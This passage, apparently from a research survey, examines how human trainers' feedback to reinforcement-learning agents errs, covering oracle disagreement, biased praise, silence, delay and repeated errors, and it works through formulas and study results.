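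Poor labelling would be surprising here. The labels come from *Preference Transformer* (2023), whose authors labelled the clips themselves because they knew the tasks well, and *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) describes the labellers as domain experts with specific criteria. Random carelessness also pushes disagreement towards 50%, not past it. But each pen dataset has only 100 labelled pairs, according to *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023), so each disagreement rate has a margin of error of about ten percentage points. Guessing could easily have produced the 55% rate, and would produce 60% or more about once in 35 tries.

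The labellers may instead have judged the clips by something other than the reward. *Preference Transformer* also reports high disagreement between people and the reward on its other tasks. In one example, the reward was higher for a clip in which a four-legged robot was closer to the goal but had flipped over, while the person chose the other clip. In the walking task, labellers were instructed to mark down a robot that was about to fall, even if it had travelled further, so some of the disagreement was deliberate. The paper doesn't include instructions for the pen task, so it is unclear what standard the labellers applied there.

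People may also judge whether the agent made good decisions, which its reward during a short clip can fail to show. Suppose an agent is five steps from its goal and loses one point per step. In one two-step clip it moves towards the goal, and in another it moves away. Both clips have a total of −2, so the usual oracle calls them equal, but most people would prefer the first. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose to compare clips by regret, the amount by which a clip lowers the best total the agent can still achieve. When actions have predictable results,

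regret = V(start) − (reward in the clip + V(end)),

where V is the most reward the agent can still collect from a state. For the first clip this is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0, and for the second it is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. In a grid-world study, Knox and colleagues found that regret predicted people's choices better than reward totals did, and that agents trained on this assumption matched people's goals better.

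If the pen labels were mostly noise, agents should have trouble learning from them. The method in *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* scored 76.3 on pen-human and 75.1 on pen-cloned, where 0 is a random policy and 100 is an expert. These scores are weaker evidence for the labels than they seem, because the agents learned from fixed recordings, and an agent that stays close to competent recorded behaviour can do well even with a wrong reward.

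A better comparison keeps the recordings and the learning algorithm the same and changes only the source of the labels. *Uni-RLHF* (2024) did this with about 100 paid workers who had no experience of reinforcement learning. With one standard setup, the workers' labels led to a score of 57.3 on pen-human, against 50.2 for labels computed from the reward. On pen-cloned, the scores were 62.9 and 59.9. The differences are small and come from three runs, but they suggest that human labels for the pen task are about as useful as labels computed from its reward. They do not show whether the earlier labels were good.

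The 60% is a rate of disagreement, and nobody has shown how much of it is error. Using it as the flip rate in a simulated trainer would be a mistake, because an agent that estimates C would infer that the trainer is usually wrong and learn to reverse its labels. That would be harmful if the original labellers had a sound standard of their own.

The choice of yardstick also affects comparisons between methods. In the *Preference Transformer* experiments on hopping and walking tasks, training with a standard reward model gave an average score of 79.6 with labels from the reward and 62.4 with human labels. The paper's own method scored 80.1 and 83.7. The methods were therefore about 21 points apart with human labels, but less than one point apart with labels from the reward.

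### Checks before counting errors

In a small game, a researcher can compute the value of every action in every state and accept all those that tie for best. If the values are estimates from a trained agent, exact ties will be rare, so the oracle needs a tolerance, such as the value lost by wasting one step. Reporting people's accuracy with and without the tolerance shows how much of their apparent error comes from the oracle.

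**Trainers should be told what to judge.** In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) trained people to judge by either total reward or regret, which brought their choices closer to that standard. Changing only the wording of the question also had this effect in some settings. The same person can therefore have different error rates depending on the question. In *Residual Reward Models*, Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025) showed their five volunteers each clip's total reward as a "soft reference", which could also bring the labels closer to the reward.

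Asking several judges to label the same choices twice would help show whether they contradict the oracle by mistake or because they share a different standard. Suppose two people each contradict the oracle 60% of the time because of independent slips. They will agree with each other on 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of two-way choices. If they agree on 90%, they probably share a standard that the oracle lacks. This check would take little time for the pen data, because most of the label sets in *Preference Transformer* took ten minutes or less to collect.

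Asking people the same question more than once shows how much of the disagreement comes from slips. *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026) lets people select several acceptable robot actions for a scene, and estimates noise from how consistently each person answers a repeated question. It treats differences between people as differences in preference. However, someone who has misunderstood the task can give the same wrong answer each time.

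Discussion can help find such misunderstandings. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), researchers who compared pairs of summaries agreed with one another about 65% of the time on the hardest pairs and 80% on the easiest, but about 95% of the time when they discussed the pairs. Judges should record their own answers before the discussion, since some may give way to a confident colleague.

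If the trainers' disagreements with the oracle are random slips, they should be scattered. If they cluster in a few states, or nearly all go in the same direction, the researcher should watch those cases again and ask the trainers for their reasons. Pairs of clips with almost equal reward totals should be examined separately. *Online Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-augmented Feedback from Large Language Model* (2024) found that a language model agreed with the reward on only about 70% of pairs, and suggests that this may be partly because the reward always ranks one clip above the other, even when the two are similar.

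Researchers should check that the oracle is the right yardstick before they remove any labels. *Uni-RLHF* raised its workers' agreement with experts to 98% on a simulated driving task by showing them worked examples and discarding labels from those who fell below an accuracy threshold. This makes the dataset cleaner, but anyone who wants to measure how people err needs the unfiltered labels.

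## Measuring one-sided feedback and silence

Even with a sound oracle, a single value of C does not show whether a trainer praises or criticises too readily. It also leaves out every action the trainer did not comment on.

### Why one error rate is not enough

Suppose an agent takes equal numbers of good and bad actions, and the trainer comments on all of them. The trainer says "right" to 95% of the good actions and 45% of the bad ones. The trainer's accuracy is therefore 95% on good actions, 55% on bad ones, and 75% overall.

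How much weight an agent should give a label depends on the label's likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the label is after a good action and after a bad one. With C = 0.75, Advise gives both labels a ratio of 0.75 / 0.25 = 3. But this trainer says "right" after 95% of good actions and 45% of bad ones, a ratio of only 2.1, so Advise gives praise too much weight. The trainer says "wrong" after 55% of bad actions and 5% of good ones, a ratio of 11, so Advise gives criticism far too little weight.

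If an action has three "right" labels and one "wrong", Advise computes a 90% probability that the action is good. With the correct ratios, the odds are 2.11³ / 11, or 0.86 to 1, which is a probability of 46%.

With enough labels, this agent will still learn to reject bad actions, because the trainer calls them "wrong" slightly more often than "right". If a more lenient trainer approved 55% of the bad actions, average accuracy would be 70%, but Advise with C = 0.7 would grow more confident in bad actions with every batch of labels. Fixed-rate flips at 70% accuracy cannot cause this failure.

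Measured accuracy also depends on how often the agent's actions are good. The first trainer (95% and 45%) is correct 91% of the time when 90% of the actions are good, but only 59% of the time when 10% are. A researcher who measures C on a skilled agent will therefore overestimate it for a beginner.

Methods that turn labels into points have a different problem. Suppose an agent gains one point for "right" and loses one for "wrong", and keeps stepping towards its goal and back again. With the first trainer, it gains an average of 0.9 points for the good step and loses 0.1 for the bad one, so each round trip adds 0.8 points. If later points count as much as earlier ones, the agent can collect more by going back and forth forever than by finishing the task. With fixed-rate flips at 75% accuracy, the points for the two steps cancel out on average.

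### How much people praise, and why

In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006) had 18 people teach a simulated robot called Sophie to bake a cake. The robot used Q-learning in a kitchen with about 10,000 states. It had to mix flour and eggs in a bowl, pour the batter into a tray and put the tray in the oven. Trainers could use the mouse to send a reward between −1 and 1 at any time.

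On average, 69.8% of a trainer's rewards were positive. Most trainers already gave more positive than negative rewards in the first quarter of the session, well before the robot behaved correctly. This counts against what Thomaz and colleagues first suspected, that the robot earned more praise because it had improved.

They offer two other explanations. Trainers may have used praise as encouragement, and several said in interviews that they expected the robot to learn better from positive feedback. Or trainers may have given up on criticism because a Q-learning agent shows no immediate reaction to it and so seems to ignore it. This study did not distinguish between these explanations.

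Some of the praise was not about past behaviour. Trainers could attach a reward to a particular object. Although the instructions described all rewards as feedback, 15 of the 18 trainers rewarded the bowl or the tray while it stood empty on the shelf, which Thomaz and colleagues interpret as a hint to use it next. For eight trainers, fewer than half of the object rewards were for the object the robot had last used.

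The learning algorithm treated these hints as ordinary rewards. Suppose the robot had just put the flour back on the shelf, and a trainer praised the bowl to get the robot to pick it up. The algorithm credited that praise to putting back the flour. In a log of labels, the trainer appears to approve of a bad action, but may have understood the task perfectly.

Extra buttons can separate these messages. In their second paper with the main title *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz and Breazeal (2006) changed the robot so that it could also take guidance about what to do next. In another user study, the robot learned significantly better on several measures. Cederborg and colleagues cite a 2008 study by Thomaz and Breazeal in which a button for encouragement made people less likely to use the evaluation button for that purpose.

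Later studies also found more praise than criticism, but did not establish why. Eggers, Dai and Gombolay (2025), in *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)*, tested whether a robot's appearance affects the feedback people give. Fourteen people judged recordings of a robot arm moving a soft toy, with either a plain or a cute face on the robot's screen. For each face, they saw two successes and two failures. The average ratio of positive to negative feedback was 1.71 with the plain face and 2.65 with the cute one. This difference could be due to chance (p = 0.061), although Eggers and colleagues treat it as a real effect in their conclusion. They also cite a study by Knox and Stone in which 17% of participants kept praising an agent that played Tetris terribly.

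### A high share of praise is not an error rate

In Bignold and colleagues' Mountain Car trial, ten people gave evaluative feedback. On average, 66.22% of a trainer's labels were positive, and individual trainers ranged from 57.14% to 100%. Bignold and colleagues count any deviation from 50% as bias. That standard is right only if half of the actions the trainers commented on were good, and the paper does not report how many were.

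If a share g of the judged actions is good, and the trainer says "right" to a share a of the good actions and a share b of the bad ones, then

positive share = g × a + (1 − g) × b.

Very different trainers can produce the same result:

| Trainer | Good actions judged | "Right" to good actions | "Right" to bad actions | Positive share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 50% | 95% | 45% | 70% |
| Flawless | 70% | 100% | 0% | 70% |
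| Fixed-rate flips | 90% | 75% | 25% | 70% |

The figures from Mountain Car also rest on few labels. Participants across the trial's two groups averaged 9.15 pieces of advice each, and the group that suggested actions gave more than twice as many as the group that judged them. The judges therefore averaged at most about six labels each.

Bignold and colleagues conclude that people are more likely to comment on actions they consider correct. If so, the high share of praise may come partly from trainers staying silent about actions they consider wrong. For example, if a trainer praises every good action and ignores every bad one, 100% of the feedback is positive even though the trainer has made no mistakes.

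### What silence means

In their Pac-Man experiment, Cederborg and colleagues also tested whether an agent could learn from the 30% of moves that people left unlabelled, which Advise ignores. The volunteers first judged the videos without instructions about silence. They then judged mirror images of the same videos in two groups of 13, each with different instructions.

- One group learned that Pac-Man would take silence to mean it had made no mistake. They were to press "bad" whenever it could have done better, and "correct" only when they were sure it had made the best move.
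- The other group learned that Pac-Man would take silence to mean it could have done better. They were to press "correct" for reasonably good moves, and "bad" only for serious mistakes.

| Instructions | Board 2 | Board 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 462 | 413 |
| Silence means good | 447 | 371 |
| Silence means bad | 459 | 410 |

These are the agent's average scores per game. Without a trainer it scored 426 and 354, so the agent lost most of the benefit of people's help on board 3 when they were told that silence meant "good". This is probably because these volunteers stopped pressing a button for ordinary good moves. If the agent ignored silence here, as Advise normally does, it missed that approval. Everyone received the instructions in the second round, so practice or boredom may have lowered both groups' scores, but neither easily explains the gap between the groups.

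Cederborg and colleagues also kept the labels the same and changed only how the agent interpreted silence. With the labels from the first round, the agent learned faster when it counted silence as "good". Counting silence as "good" worked better than counting it as "bad" even with labels from the volunteers who had been told that it meant "bad".

This does not show that people use silence to approve. Cederborg and colleagues attribute part of the effect to the filmed play being better than random. Suppose 80% of the filmed moves are good and the trainer is equally likely to stay silent after good and bad ones. Silence then carries no information, but an agent that treats it as "good" is still correct 80% of the time. The agent benefits from the assumption that most moves are good, which Advise lacks because it starts from even odds.

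Cederborg and colleagues add that silence may mean "acceptable" for one trainer, "poor" for another and nothing at all for a third.

### Modelling a trainer's silence

Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, built these differences into a model of the trainer. After each action, the trainer decides whether it was correct and gets this wrong with probability ε. The trainer then stays silent with probability μ+ if the action seemed correct, and with probability μ− if it seemed incorrect. Otherwise the trainer gives the matching label.

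Two kinds of event produce silence after a correct action: the trainer judged it correctly and said nothing, or misjudged it and said nothing. Adding their probabilities, and doing the same for an incorrect action, gives

P(silence | correct) = (1 − ε)μ+ + εμ−

P(silence | incorrect) = εμ+ + (1 − ε)μ−.

A trainer might misjudge 5% of actions and stay silent after 10% of the actions that seem correct (μ+) and 90% of those that seem incorrect (μ−). The probability of silence is then 0.14 after a correct action and 0.86 after an incorrect one, so silence is about six times as probable after an incorrect action. Two silences favor "incorrect" by about 38 to 1, which outweighs the 19 to 1 (0.95 / 0.05) in favor of "correct" from one "right". If μ+ and μ− are equal, silence gives no evidence about whether the action was correct.

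Loftin and colleagues studied which strategies people use by having them train a cartoon dog to chase away rats that came from the four sides of a screen. Paid workers recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk trained a dog, a robot, a snake or an arrow. A strategy was called balanced if the trainer commented on more than half of the correct actions and more than half of the incorrect ones. A reward-focused trainer commented on more than half of the correct actions but not of the incorrect ones, and a punishment-focused trainer did the reverse. An inactive trainer commented on less than half of each.

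| Strategy | Volunteers' sessions | Paid workers' sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 93 | 446 |
| Reward-focused | 125 | 59 |
| Punishment-focused | 6 | 4 |
| Inactive | 3 | 10 |

Reward-focused training accounted for 55% of the volunteers' sessions but only 11% of the paid workers', though the workers' figures exclude sessions in which the agent learned less than half of the task. Many of the volunteers came from dog-training communities, where rewarding good behaviour and ignoring bad behaviour is a common method. In the first volunteer study, people with more experience of training dogs were more likely to use this strategy. Researchers therefore have to measure the meaning of silence separately for each group of trainers. Strategy did not differ significantly between people whose agent looked like a dog and those whose agent looked like a robot.

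Loftin and colleagues built two learning algorithms from the model. SABL needs values for μ+ and μ− in advance, while I-SABL infers the trainer's strategy from the feedback. In a simulated grid world with a reward-focused trainer, SABL took an average of 65 steps to identify the correct policy when it assumed the right strategy and 153 when it ignored silence. I-SABL took 69. When SABL assumed a punishment-focused trainer, it treated silence as approval and failed in most runs.

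The simulated trainer followed the same model as the algorithms, so this test has the same weakness as testing Advise with fixed-rate flips. The evidence from people is more useful. In the second volunteer study, I-SABL learned the whole task in 50% of its sessions, compared with 23% for a version of SABL that ignored silence. But about three-quarters of the study's sessions began with a reward-focused strategy, which makes silence unusually informative. I-SABL would probably have gained less with the paid workers. Some trainers also changed strategy during a session, which the model does not allow for.

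The model still uses a single ε, so "right" and "wrong" have the same likelihood ratio, (1 − ε) / ε. It cannot represent a trainer who comments on every action and approves 95% of the good ones and 45% of the bad ones. Loftin and colleagues estimated ε at 0.085 for the volunteers and 0.034 in one study of paid workers. They could calculate it only from explicit labels, because silence doesn't show whether a trainer misjudged an action.

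### Estimating the rates

A model that covers both problems needs the probabilities of "right", "wrong" and silence after good actions, and the same three after bad actions. A researcher can estimate them as follows.

1. **Record every action the trainer could have judged.** The log should include actions without labels, and note when the trainer was away or had no time to respond. Separate buttons for encouragement and hints keep those messages out of the counts.

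2. **Sort the actions with the oracle, then count the responses.** Here is an invented trainer who is silent 30% of the time overall, and whose comments have the same error rates as those of the lenient trainer:

| | "Right" | "Wrong" | Silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 good actions | 76 | 4 | 20 |
| 100 bad actions | 27 | 33 | 40 |
| Probability after good / after bad | 2.81 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| Weight (logarithm of the ratio) | +1.03 | −2.11 | −0.69 |

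3. **Calculate the shares within each row.** The share of good actions that receive "right" describes the trainer. The share of "right" labels that are correct also depends on how many good actions the agent took, so it will change as the agent learns.

4. **Collect enough bad actions.** With 100 bad actions, a measured approval rate of 45% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. With 20, the margin is about 22 points. A skilled agent may make so few mistakes that the researcher has to add recordings of bad play.

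5. **Allow for rare responses.** If the trainer never called a good action "wrong", the table would give "wrong" unlimited weight. Adding one to each count before calculating the shares prevents this.

6. **Estimate the rates for each trainer where the data allow it.** An average over balanced and reward-focused trainers gives silence a weight that is too large for the first group and too small for the second. For a trainer with few labels, the group's rates are a reasonable starting point.

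The agent can then add up the evidence for an action:

log-odds that the action is good = ln(g / (1 − g)) + the weights of all its labels and silences,

where g is the share of good actions expected before any feedback. Keeping g separate prevents the agent from mistaking a run of good play for approval by silence.

Suppose g is 0.5 and an action has received two "right" labels and three silences from the trainer in the table. The weights almost cancel, so the probability that the action is good is about 50%. Advise would ignore the silences and, with C set to 0.78 (the share of this trainer's comments that are correct), give a probability of 93%.

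The sum treats each silence as independent evidence. A trainer who looks away for a minute produces many silences with one cause, so the researcher should either leave out that minute or count it as a single silence.

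## Measuring delayed feedback

A fixed-rate simulated trainer gives feedback immediately, but a person's label may arrive after the agent has acted again. A program that attaches each label to the latest action will then label the wrong one. Suppose Pac-Man turns away from the ghost, then turns back towards it half a second later. If the trainer's "right" for the first turn arrives after the second, the log will show the trainer approving of the turn towards the ghost.

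### How lateness looks like inaccuracy

Suppose a trainer judges 95% of actions correctly, but 60% of the labels arrive one step late. Half of the agent's actions are good, and each action is independent of the one before. A label that arrives on time is correct 95% of the time. A late label was meant for a different action, so it fits the current one only half the time. The trainer's measured accuracy is

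0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.68.

The same delay does much less harm to action advice. Suppose there are two possible actions, and neighbouring states share the same best action 95% of the time. A late suggestion is correct if the trainer was right and the best action stayed the same, or if the trainer was wrong and the best action switched. The probability of this is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905, so the measured accuracy is

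0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.905 = 0.92.

With C = 0.68, Advise gives each judgement a weight of 0.75, about a quarter of the 2.94 appropriate for a trainer with 95% accuracy. The agent would therefore underweight a good trainer's feedback. It should correct the timing instead, because changing C does not reassign a label to the action the trainer meant.

Delay can also look like leniency. If 90% of the agent's actions are good, most late labels are "right", because the trainer was mostly reacting to good actions. The same trainer then appears to approve 90% of the good actions and 54% of the bad ones, and measured accuracy rises from 68% to 85%. Researchers should therefore check the timing of labels before they calculate separate error rates for good and bad actions.

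### Judging and suggesting actions in Mountain Car

Bignold and colleagues also compared the accuracy of judgements and suggestions in their Mountain Car trial. The participants were 20 university students with no experience of machine learning. Ten judged the car's last action, and 66% of their labels were positive. The other ten suggested the car's next action. All 20 had a five-minute introduction that explained how to solve the task.

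At each step, the students had 500 ms to press one of two keys, and they could lengthen or shorten this window by 25%. A judgement added or subtracted a point from the agent's reward. The agent always followed a suggestion. If a student pressed nothing, the agent carried on as usual. Each student took part in only one episode, and stopped when the agent seemed to have learned the task or when they got tired of giving advice.

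Bignold and colleagues compared every piece of advice with the optimal rule for this task, which is to accelerate in the direction of travel. The suggestions were almost twice as accurate as the judgements, and their accuracy varied much less from person to person. Since accuracy cannot exceed 100%, the judgements cannot have been correct much more than half the time, which is about as good as guessing.

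Bignold and colleagues hypothesize that the judgements arrived late. The best action in Mountain Car usually stays the same from one step to the next, so a late suggestion is usually still correct. But an untrained agent chooses its actions largely at random, so a late judgement is often applied to a different action from the one the student saw.

The paper supports this with a map of accuracy in each state. Errors in the suggestions clustered in the middle of the map, where the best action switches, while errors in the judgements had no obvious pattern. Delay would produce this clustering, but so could misreading the car's motion, because the best action switches when the car changes direction, and the direction of a car that is barely moving is hard to see. The paper does not separate the two explanations, although late suggestions would name the old direction just after the switch, whereas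 misreadings would occur on both sides of it.

Suggesting actions may also have been easier than judging them. Bignold and colleagues point out that a person can suggest actions by following a simple rule, but has to assess each new choice to judge it. The two groups also saw different behavior, because the agents that followed suggestions reached higher speeds and visited more states. Bignold and colleagues recorded response times, which could help test the delay hypothesis, but did not report them.

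Delay alone could explain the result only if it were very common. Under the worked example's assumptions, measured accuracy is 0.5 + 0.45 × the share of labels that arrive on time, so an accuracy of 55% would mean that nearly nine labels in ten were late. Some of the errors may therefore have had other causes, such as leniency.

The sample is also very small, averaging at most about six labels per judge. The reported test of the difference in accuracy (t = 14.58, p ≈ 2 × 10⁻¹¹) is hard to reconcile with so few labels. If each judge gave six labels and was right about half the time, chance alone would give the judges' scores a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points. A t of 14.58 requires a standard deviation below 11 points, even if the two groups' averages were 50 points apart. The difference may well be real, but the p-value overstates the evidence.

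The students who made suggestions were more confident in their own accuracy than the judges were, and thought the agent followed their advice better. The evidence for the second difference is weak (p = 0.1146). Bignold and colleagues count it as significant because they set their threshold at exactly 0.1146.

### When the trainer has another job to do

In *Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Human Control and Feedback* (Mathewson and Pilarski, 2017), thirteen people trained a simulated humanoid robot to move its left elbow in time with its right. Unlike the Mountain Car students, who only had to watch and advise, these trainers also had to help control the robot. They wore an armband that measured muscle activity, and had to flex their wrist when the robot's right elbow bent and relax it when the elbow straightened. The agent used this signal to choose its movements. With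 their other hand, the trainers could press a key to reward or punish the agent.

Each person controlled the robot, gave feedback, or did both, in random order. Mathewson and Pilarski also ran two simulated conditions 30 times each. In one, a simulated trainer commented on 10% of the steps and was correct 80% of the time. The other had no feedback.

People took about 20 time steps to change their muscle signal after the robot's right elbow began to move. Mathewson and Pilarski put this delay at 660 ms, although 20 steps would last 600 ms at their stated rate of one step every 30 ms. They measured the delay in the control signal, not in the feedback, which may well take longer because it requires a judgement rather than a trained movement. Even if feedback had the same delay, each label would arrive about 20 steps after the action it judged. Their system spread each label forwards over later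 steps instead of moving it back to earlier ones, which can support learning when those later steps are also close to optimal.

People tended to give less feedback when they also had to control the robot, but the difference was not statistically significant. Their feedback also dropped while the elbow was moving, which Mathewson and Pilarski attribute to distraction. The simulated trainer's feedback, by contrast, was spread evenly over the whole movement. A researcher who interprets silence as approval or disapproval of the agent's actions could therefore be wrong, because the trainer may just have been busy.

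The agent learned about equally well in all three human conditions, including the one without feedback. The task was easy enough to learn from the environment's reward alone, so the experiment could not show how much delay harms learning. In a simulated maze, *DQN-TAMER* (2018) found that delay eliminated the benefit of adding feedback directly to the reward.

### Spreading a label over recent steps

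If the researcher knows roughly how long people take to respond, the agent can divide each label among the steps the trainer may have meant. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, introduced this method as part of TAMER, a framework in which the agent learns to predict the trainer's feedback and chooses the action with the highest prediction. They start with a probability distribution f(x) for the delay. If a step began b seconds before the label arrived and ended a seconds before it, its share of the credit is

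credit = ∫ f(x) dx, from x = a to x = b.

This is the probability that the trainer was responding to that step. In their version of Mountain Car, a step lasted about 150 ms, and Knox and Stone assumed that every delay between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds was equally likely. If a label arrives just as a step ends, the credit is as follows:

| Step, in time before the label | Share of the credit |
|---|---|
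| 0–150 ms | 0 |
| 150–300 ms | 0.25 |
| 300–450 ms | 0.375 |
| 450–600 ms | 0.375 |

The agent combines the features of these steps in the same proportions, predicts the feedback for the mixture, and compares its prediction with the actual label. It then adjusts its model to reduce the error, and steps with more credit have more influence on the adjustment.

Nineteen people trained Mountain Car agents this way. On average, the agents earned more total reward over 20 episodes than two versions of a standard learning algorithm that had no trainer. Knox and Stone did not run TAMER without credit assignment in this task, so the result does not show how much credit assignment helped.

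Knox and Stone also give a gamma distribution with shape 2.0 and scale 0.28 as an example. The average delay is 0.56 seconds, and about 13% of delays are longer than a second. Knox and Stone give no credit to the last 0.2 seconds before feedback, because they assume people cannot respond that fast, so the curve has to be shifted or cut off there. *Prosody as a Teaching Signal for Agent Learning* (2024) used the same distribution for spoken feedback 15 years later, although speaking may not take the same time as pressing a key. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021) describes the best choice of distribution as "largely unexplored".

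A simpler correction shifts all the feedback earlier by a fixed time. In *GUIDE*, Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2024) had 50 people rate agents continuously by moving a mouse pointer up and down a scale. The researchers shifted the ratings by two seconds in a bowling game and by one second in two navigation games, because these shifts had best matched ratings to the intended actions when they tried the games themselves. But the same shift may not suit everyone. In a hide-and-seek game, people with faster reflexes trained better agents, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that these people's feedback matched the agent's actions more closely.

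In *Pref-GUIDE*, Ji and Chen (2025) reused these data and compared ratings only within the same five-second window. This reduces the effect of a trainer's changing standards but does not correct for delay. They also found that similar behaviour received very different ratings at different times, which they attribute to changing standards, although ratings attached to the wrong moment could produce the same pattern.

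### What credit assignment cannot fix

Spreading a label over several steps gives some of the credit to actions the trainer did not mean. In the Mountain Car example, no step gets more than 37.5% of the credit, so at least 62.5% goes to the wrong steps. These errors tend to cancel out over many labels if the agent's actions vary. But a harmless action that nearly always comes just before a bad one will keep getting part of the blame.

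Knox and Stone assume that each label refers to a single step, and acknowledge that this will sometimes be wrong. A trainer may be judging several seconds of driving, or hinting at what the agent should do next, as people did when they praised an empty bowl in Thomaz and colleagues' kitchen experiment. Credit assignment also cannot correct a wrong judgement or supply a label that a busy trainer never gave.

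Some delays have little to do with reaction time. Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, had people supervise a simulated car and take over when it made mistakes. Some takeovers were late because the supervisor reacted too slowly. In other cases, the supervisor saw a mistake developing and may have waited to see whether the car would recover. A delay distribution based on reaction times would miss this waiting.

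Late takeovers also leave gaps in what the agent can learn. If a supervisor takes over just before the car hits a tree, the agent sees how to avoid the tree but not how to stay on the road. Zhu and colleagues measured the effect in a walking task that was too hard for people, so a program with an expert policy took over for them. They gave the same learning method equal amounts of data with different delays. Its average reward was 4,165 with short delays, 3,714 with medium ones and 3,343 with long ones. Moving the corrections back in time would not help, because the expert never demonstrated the earlier correction.

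### Finding the delay

A researcher can test for delayed feedback by replaying the same actions to the same person at several speeds, including one at which the agent waits for an answer, as Pac-Man did in Cederborg and colleagues' videos. Knox and Stone report that people can label specific actions when steps are several seconds apart, but not when there are several steps per second. If accuracy rises sharply once the steps are longer than the person's reaction time, delay is a likely cause of the errors at faster speeds. But slowing the agent also gives the trainer more time to think, which could improve the judgements themselves.

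To separate these effects, the researcher can keep the recording made at full speed and move all the labels back by different amounts. For the trainer in the worked example, who is right 95% of the time and one step late with 60% of labels, the results would be:

| Labels moved back by | Agreement with the oracle |
|---|---|
| 0 steps | 68% |
| 1 step | 77% |
| 2 steps | 50% |

Agreement peaks at one step, which is the most common delay. Even the peak is well below 95%, because moving every label also misplaces the 40% that were on time. However, the researcher can recover the true accuracy by adding up the amounts by which agreement exceeds chance. If A(k) is the agreement after moving the labels back by k steps, then

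true accuracy = 0.5 + the sum of (A(k) − 0.5) over all delays.

Here the sum is 0.5 + 0.18 + 0.27 = 0.95. The share of labels that were one step late is 0.27 / 0.45, or 60%.

The formula assumes that half of the actions are good and that each is independent of the others. Real agents often repeat themselves, which makes the peak lower and wider. The researcher can estimate the level of chance agreement by moving the labels by much more than any plausible delay, for example by a minute, if the agent's behaviour has not changed much in that time.

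Action advice is harder to test this way. In the worked example, moving the suggestions back by one step raises agreement only from 92% to 93%, because neighbouring states usually have the same best action. The test is more sensitive if the researcher uses only the suggestions made near points where the best action changes.

Milliseconds are a better unit for shifts than steps, because the results still apply if the agent runs at a different speed. The researcher should choose the shift using one part of the recording and measure accuracy on another, since picking the best of many shifts makes agreement look higher than it is.

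A researcher can measure the delay more directly by inserting obvious errors into otherwise good play at known times and recording how long the trainer takes to respond with "wrong". Repeating this at irregular intervals gives a delay distribution for that trainer and task, which the agent can use instead of a gamma curve taken from elsewhere. Trainers probably respond faster to obvious errors than to most others, so the researcher should include some subtle ones too.

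Trainers can also report their own delays. After each takeover, Zhu and colleagues asked the supervisor to rate how late it was on a four-point scale, from a minor mistake to a crash that had already happened or was unavoidable. In a highway task, agents trained with these ratings travelled an average of 928 units. The average fell to 706 when they replaced the ratings with the level of lateness they had asked the supervisors to aim for. The ratings therefore contained useful information about the delay, even though they were coarse.

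Pausing the agent to ask for a label can change the answer. Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, had 44 people work beside a robot in virtual reality and judge whether it kept its distance. Some answered a prompt after every third crate the robot delivered, while the others gave feedback whenever they wanted. Feedback was 93% positive with prompts and 78% without them, and the unprompted feedback better reflected how safe people later said they had felt. The prompts appeared just as the robot finished a task, which may have encouraged praise. Researchers who use a paused session to measure delay should therefore also collect unprompted labels at full speed and compare the share of positive feedback in both sets.

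## Measuring errors that repeat and cluster

Advise treats every label as fresh evidence about an action, although, as Cederborg and colleagues concede, a person who misjudges an action once may well do so again. Errors can cluster in three ways, each with its own remedy:

- A trainer may make the same mistake every time an action comes up in the same state. Asking that trainer again does not help, but asking someone else may.
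- Mistakes may pile up in situations that are hard to judge or that people misunderstand. If most people share the misunderstanding, asking more of them does not help either.
- Mistakes may come in runs while a trainer's attention lapses. Asking the same trainer later does help, because the lapse will have passed.

### What repeated labels are worth

With C = 0.8 and independent errors, three "right" labels give a probability of 0.985 that an action is good. If the trainer instead forms one opinion of the action at the start, with an 80% chance of being correct, and repeats it, the probability stays at 0.80 after three labels. The second and third labels add no information because they were certain to match the first.

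Many trainers probably make both repeated and independent errors. Suppose a trainer holds a fixed opinion on half of all state-action pairs, errs independently on the rest, and is right 80% of the time on both. The probability of getting three "right" labels is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.8³ = 0.656 for a good action and 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.2³ = 0.104 for a bad one. The probability that an action with three "right" labels is good is 0.656 / (0.656 + 0.104), or 0.86.

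If f is the share of pairs on which the trainer holds a fixed opinion, then n "right" labels without a single "wrong" give

P(good) = (f × C + (1 − f) × C^n) / (f + (1 − f) × (C^n + (1 − C)^n)).

| "Right" labels in a row | Independent errors (f = 0) | Fixed opinion on half (f = 0.5) | Fixed opinion on all (f = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| 3 | 0.985 | 0.863 | 0.800 |
| 5 | 0.999 | 0.849 | 0.800 |
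| 10 | 0.999999 | 0.819 | 0.800 |

When f is 0.5, the probability peaks at three labels and then falls towards 0.80. A trainer who errs independently would probably have slipped at least once in ten labels, so a long unanimous record suggests a fixed opinion, which is only as informative as one label. Four "right" labels and one "wrong" rule out a fixed opinion and give a probability of 0.985, higher than five "right" labels give. Advise ranks these two records in the opposite order. Real opinions may be persistent rather than completely fixed, which would weaken this reversal, but Advise would still raise its estimate more with each label than the evidence justifies.

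A repeated mistake also makes it harder for the agent to discover that the trainer is wrong. After three "wrong" labels on a good action, Advise multiplies that action's probability by 0.015, compared with 0.5 for an unlabelled action. The labels cut the good action's probability relative to unlabelled actions to about a thirtieth of what it was, so the agent rarely collects the reward that would reveal the mistake.

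### Evidence from interactive learning

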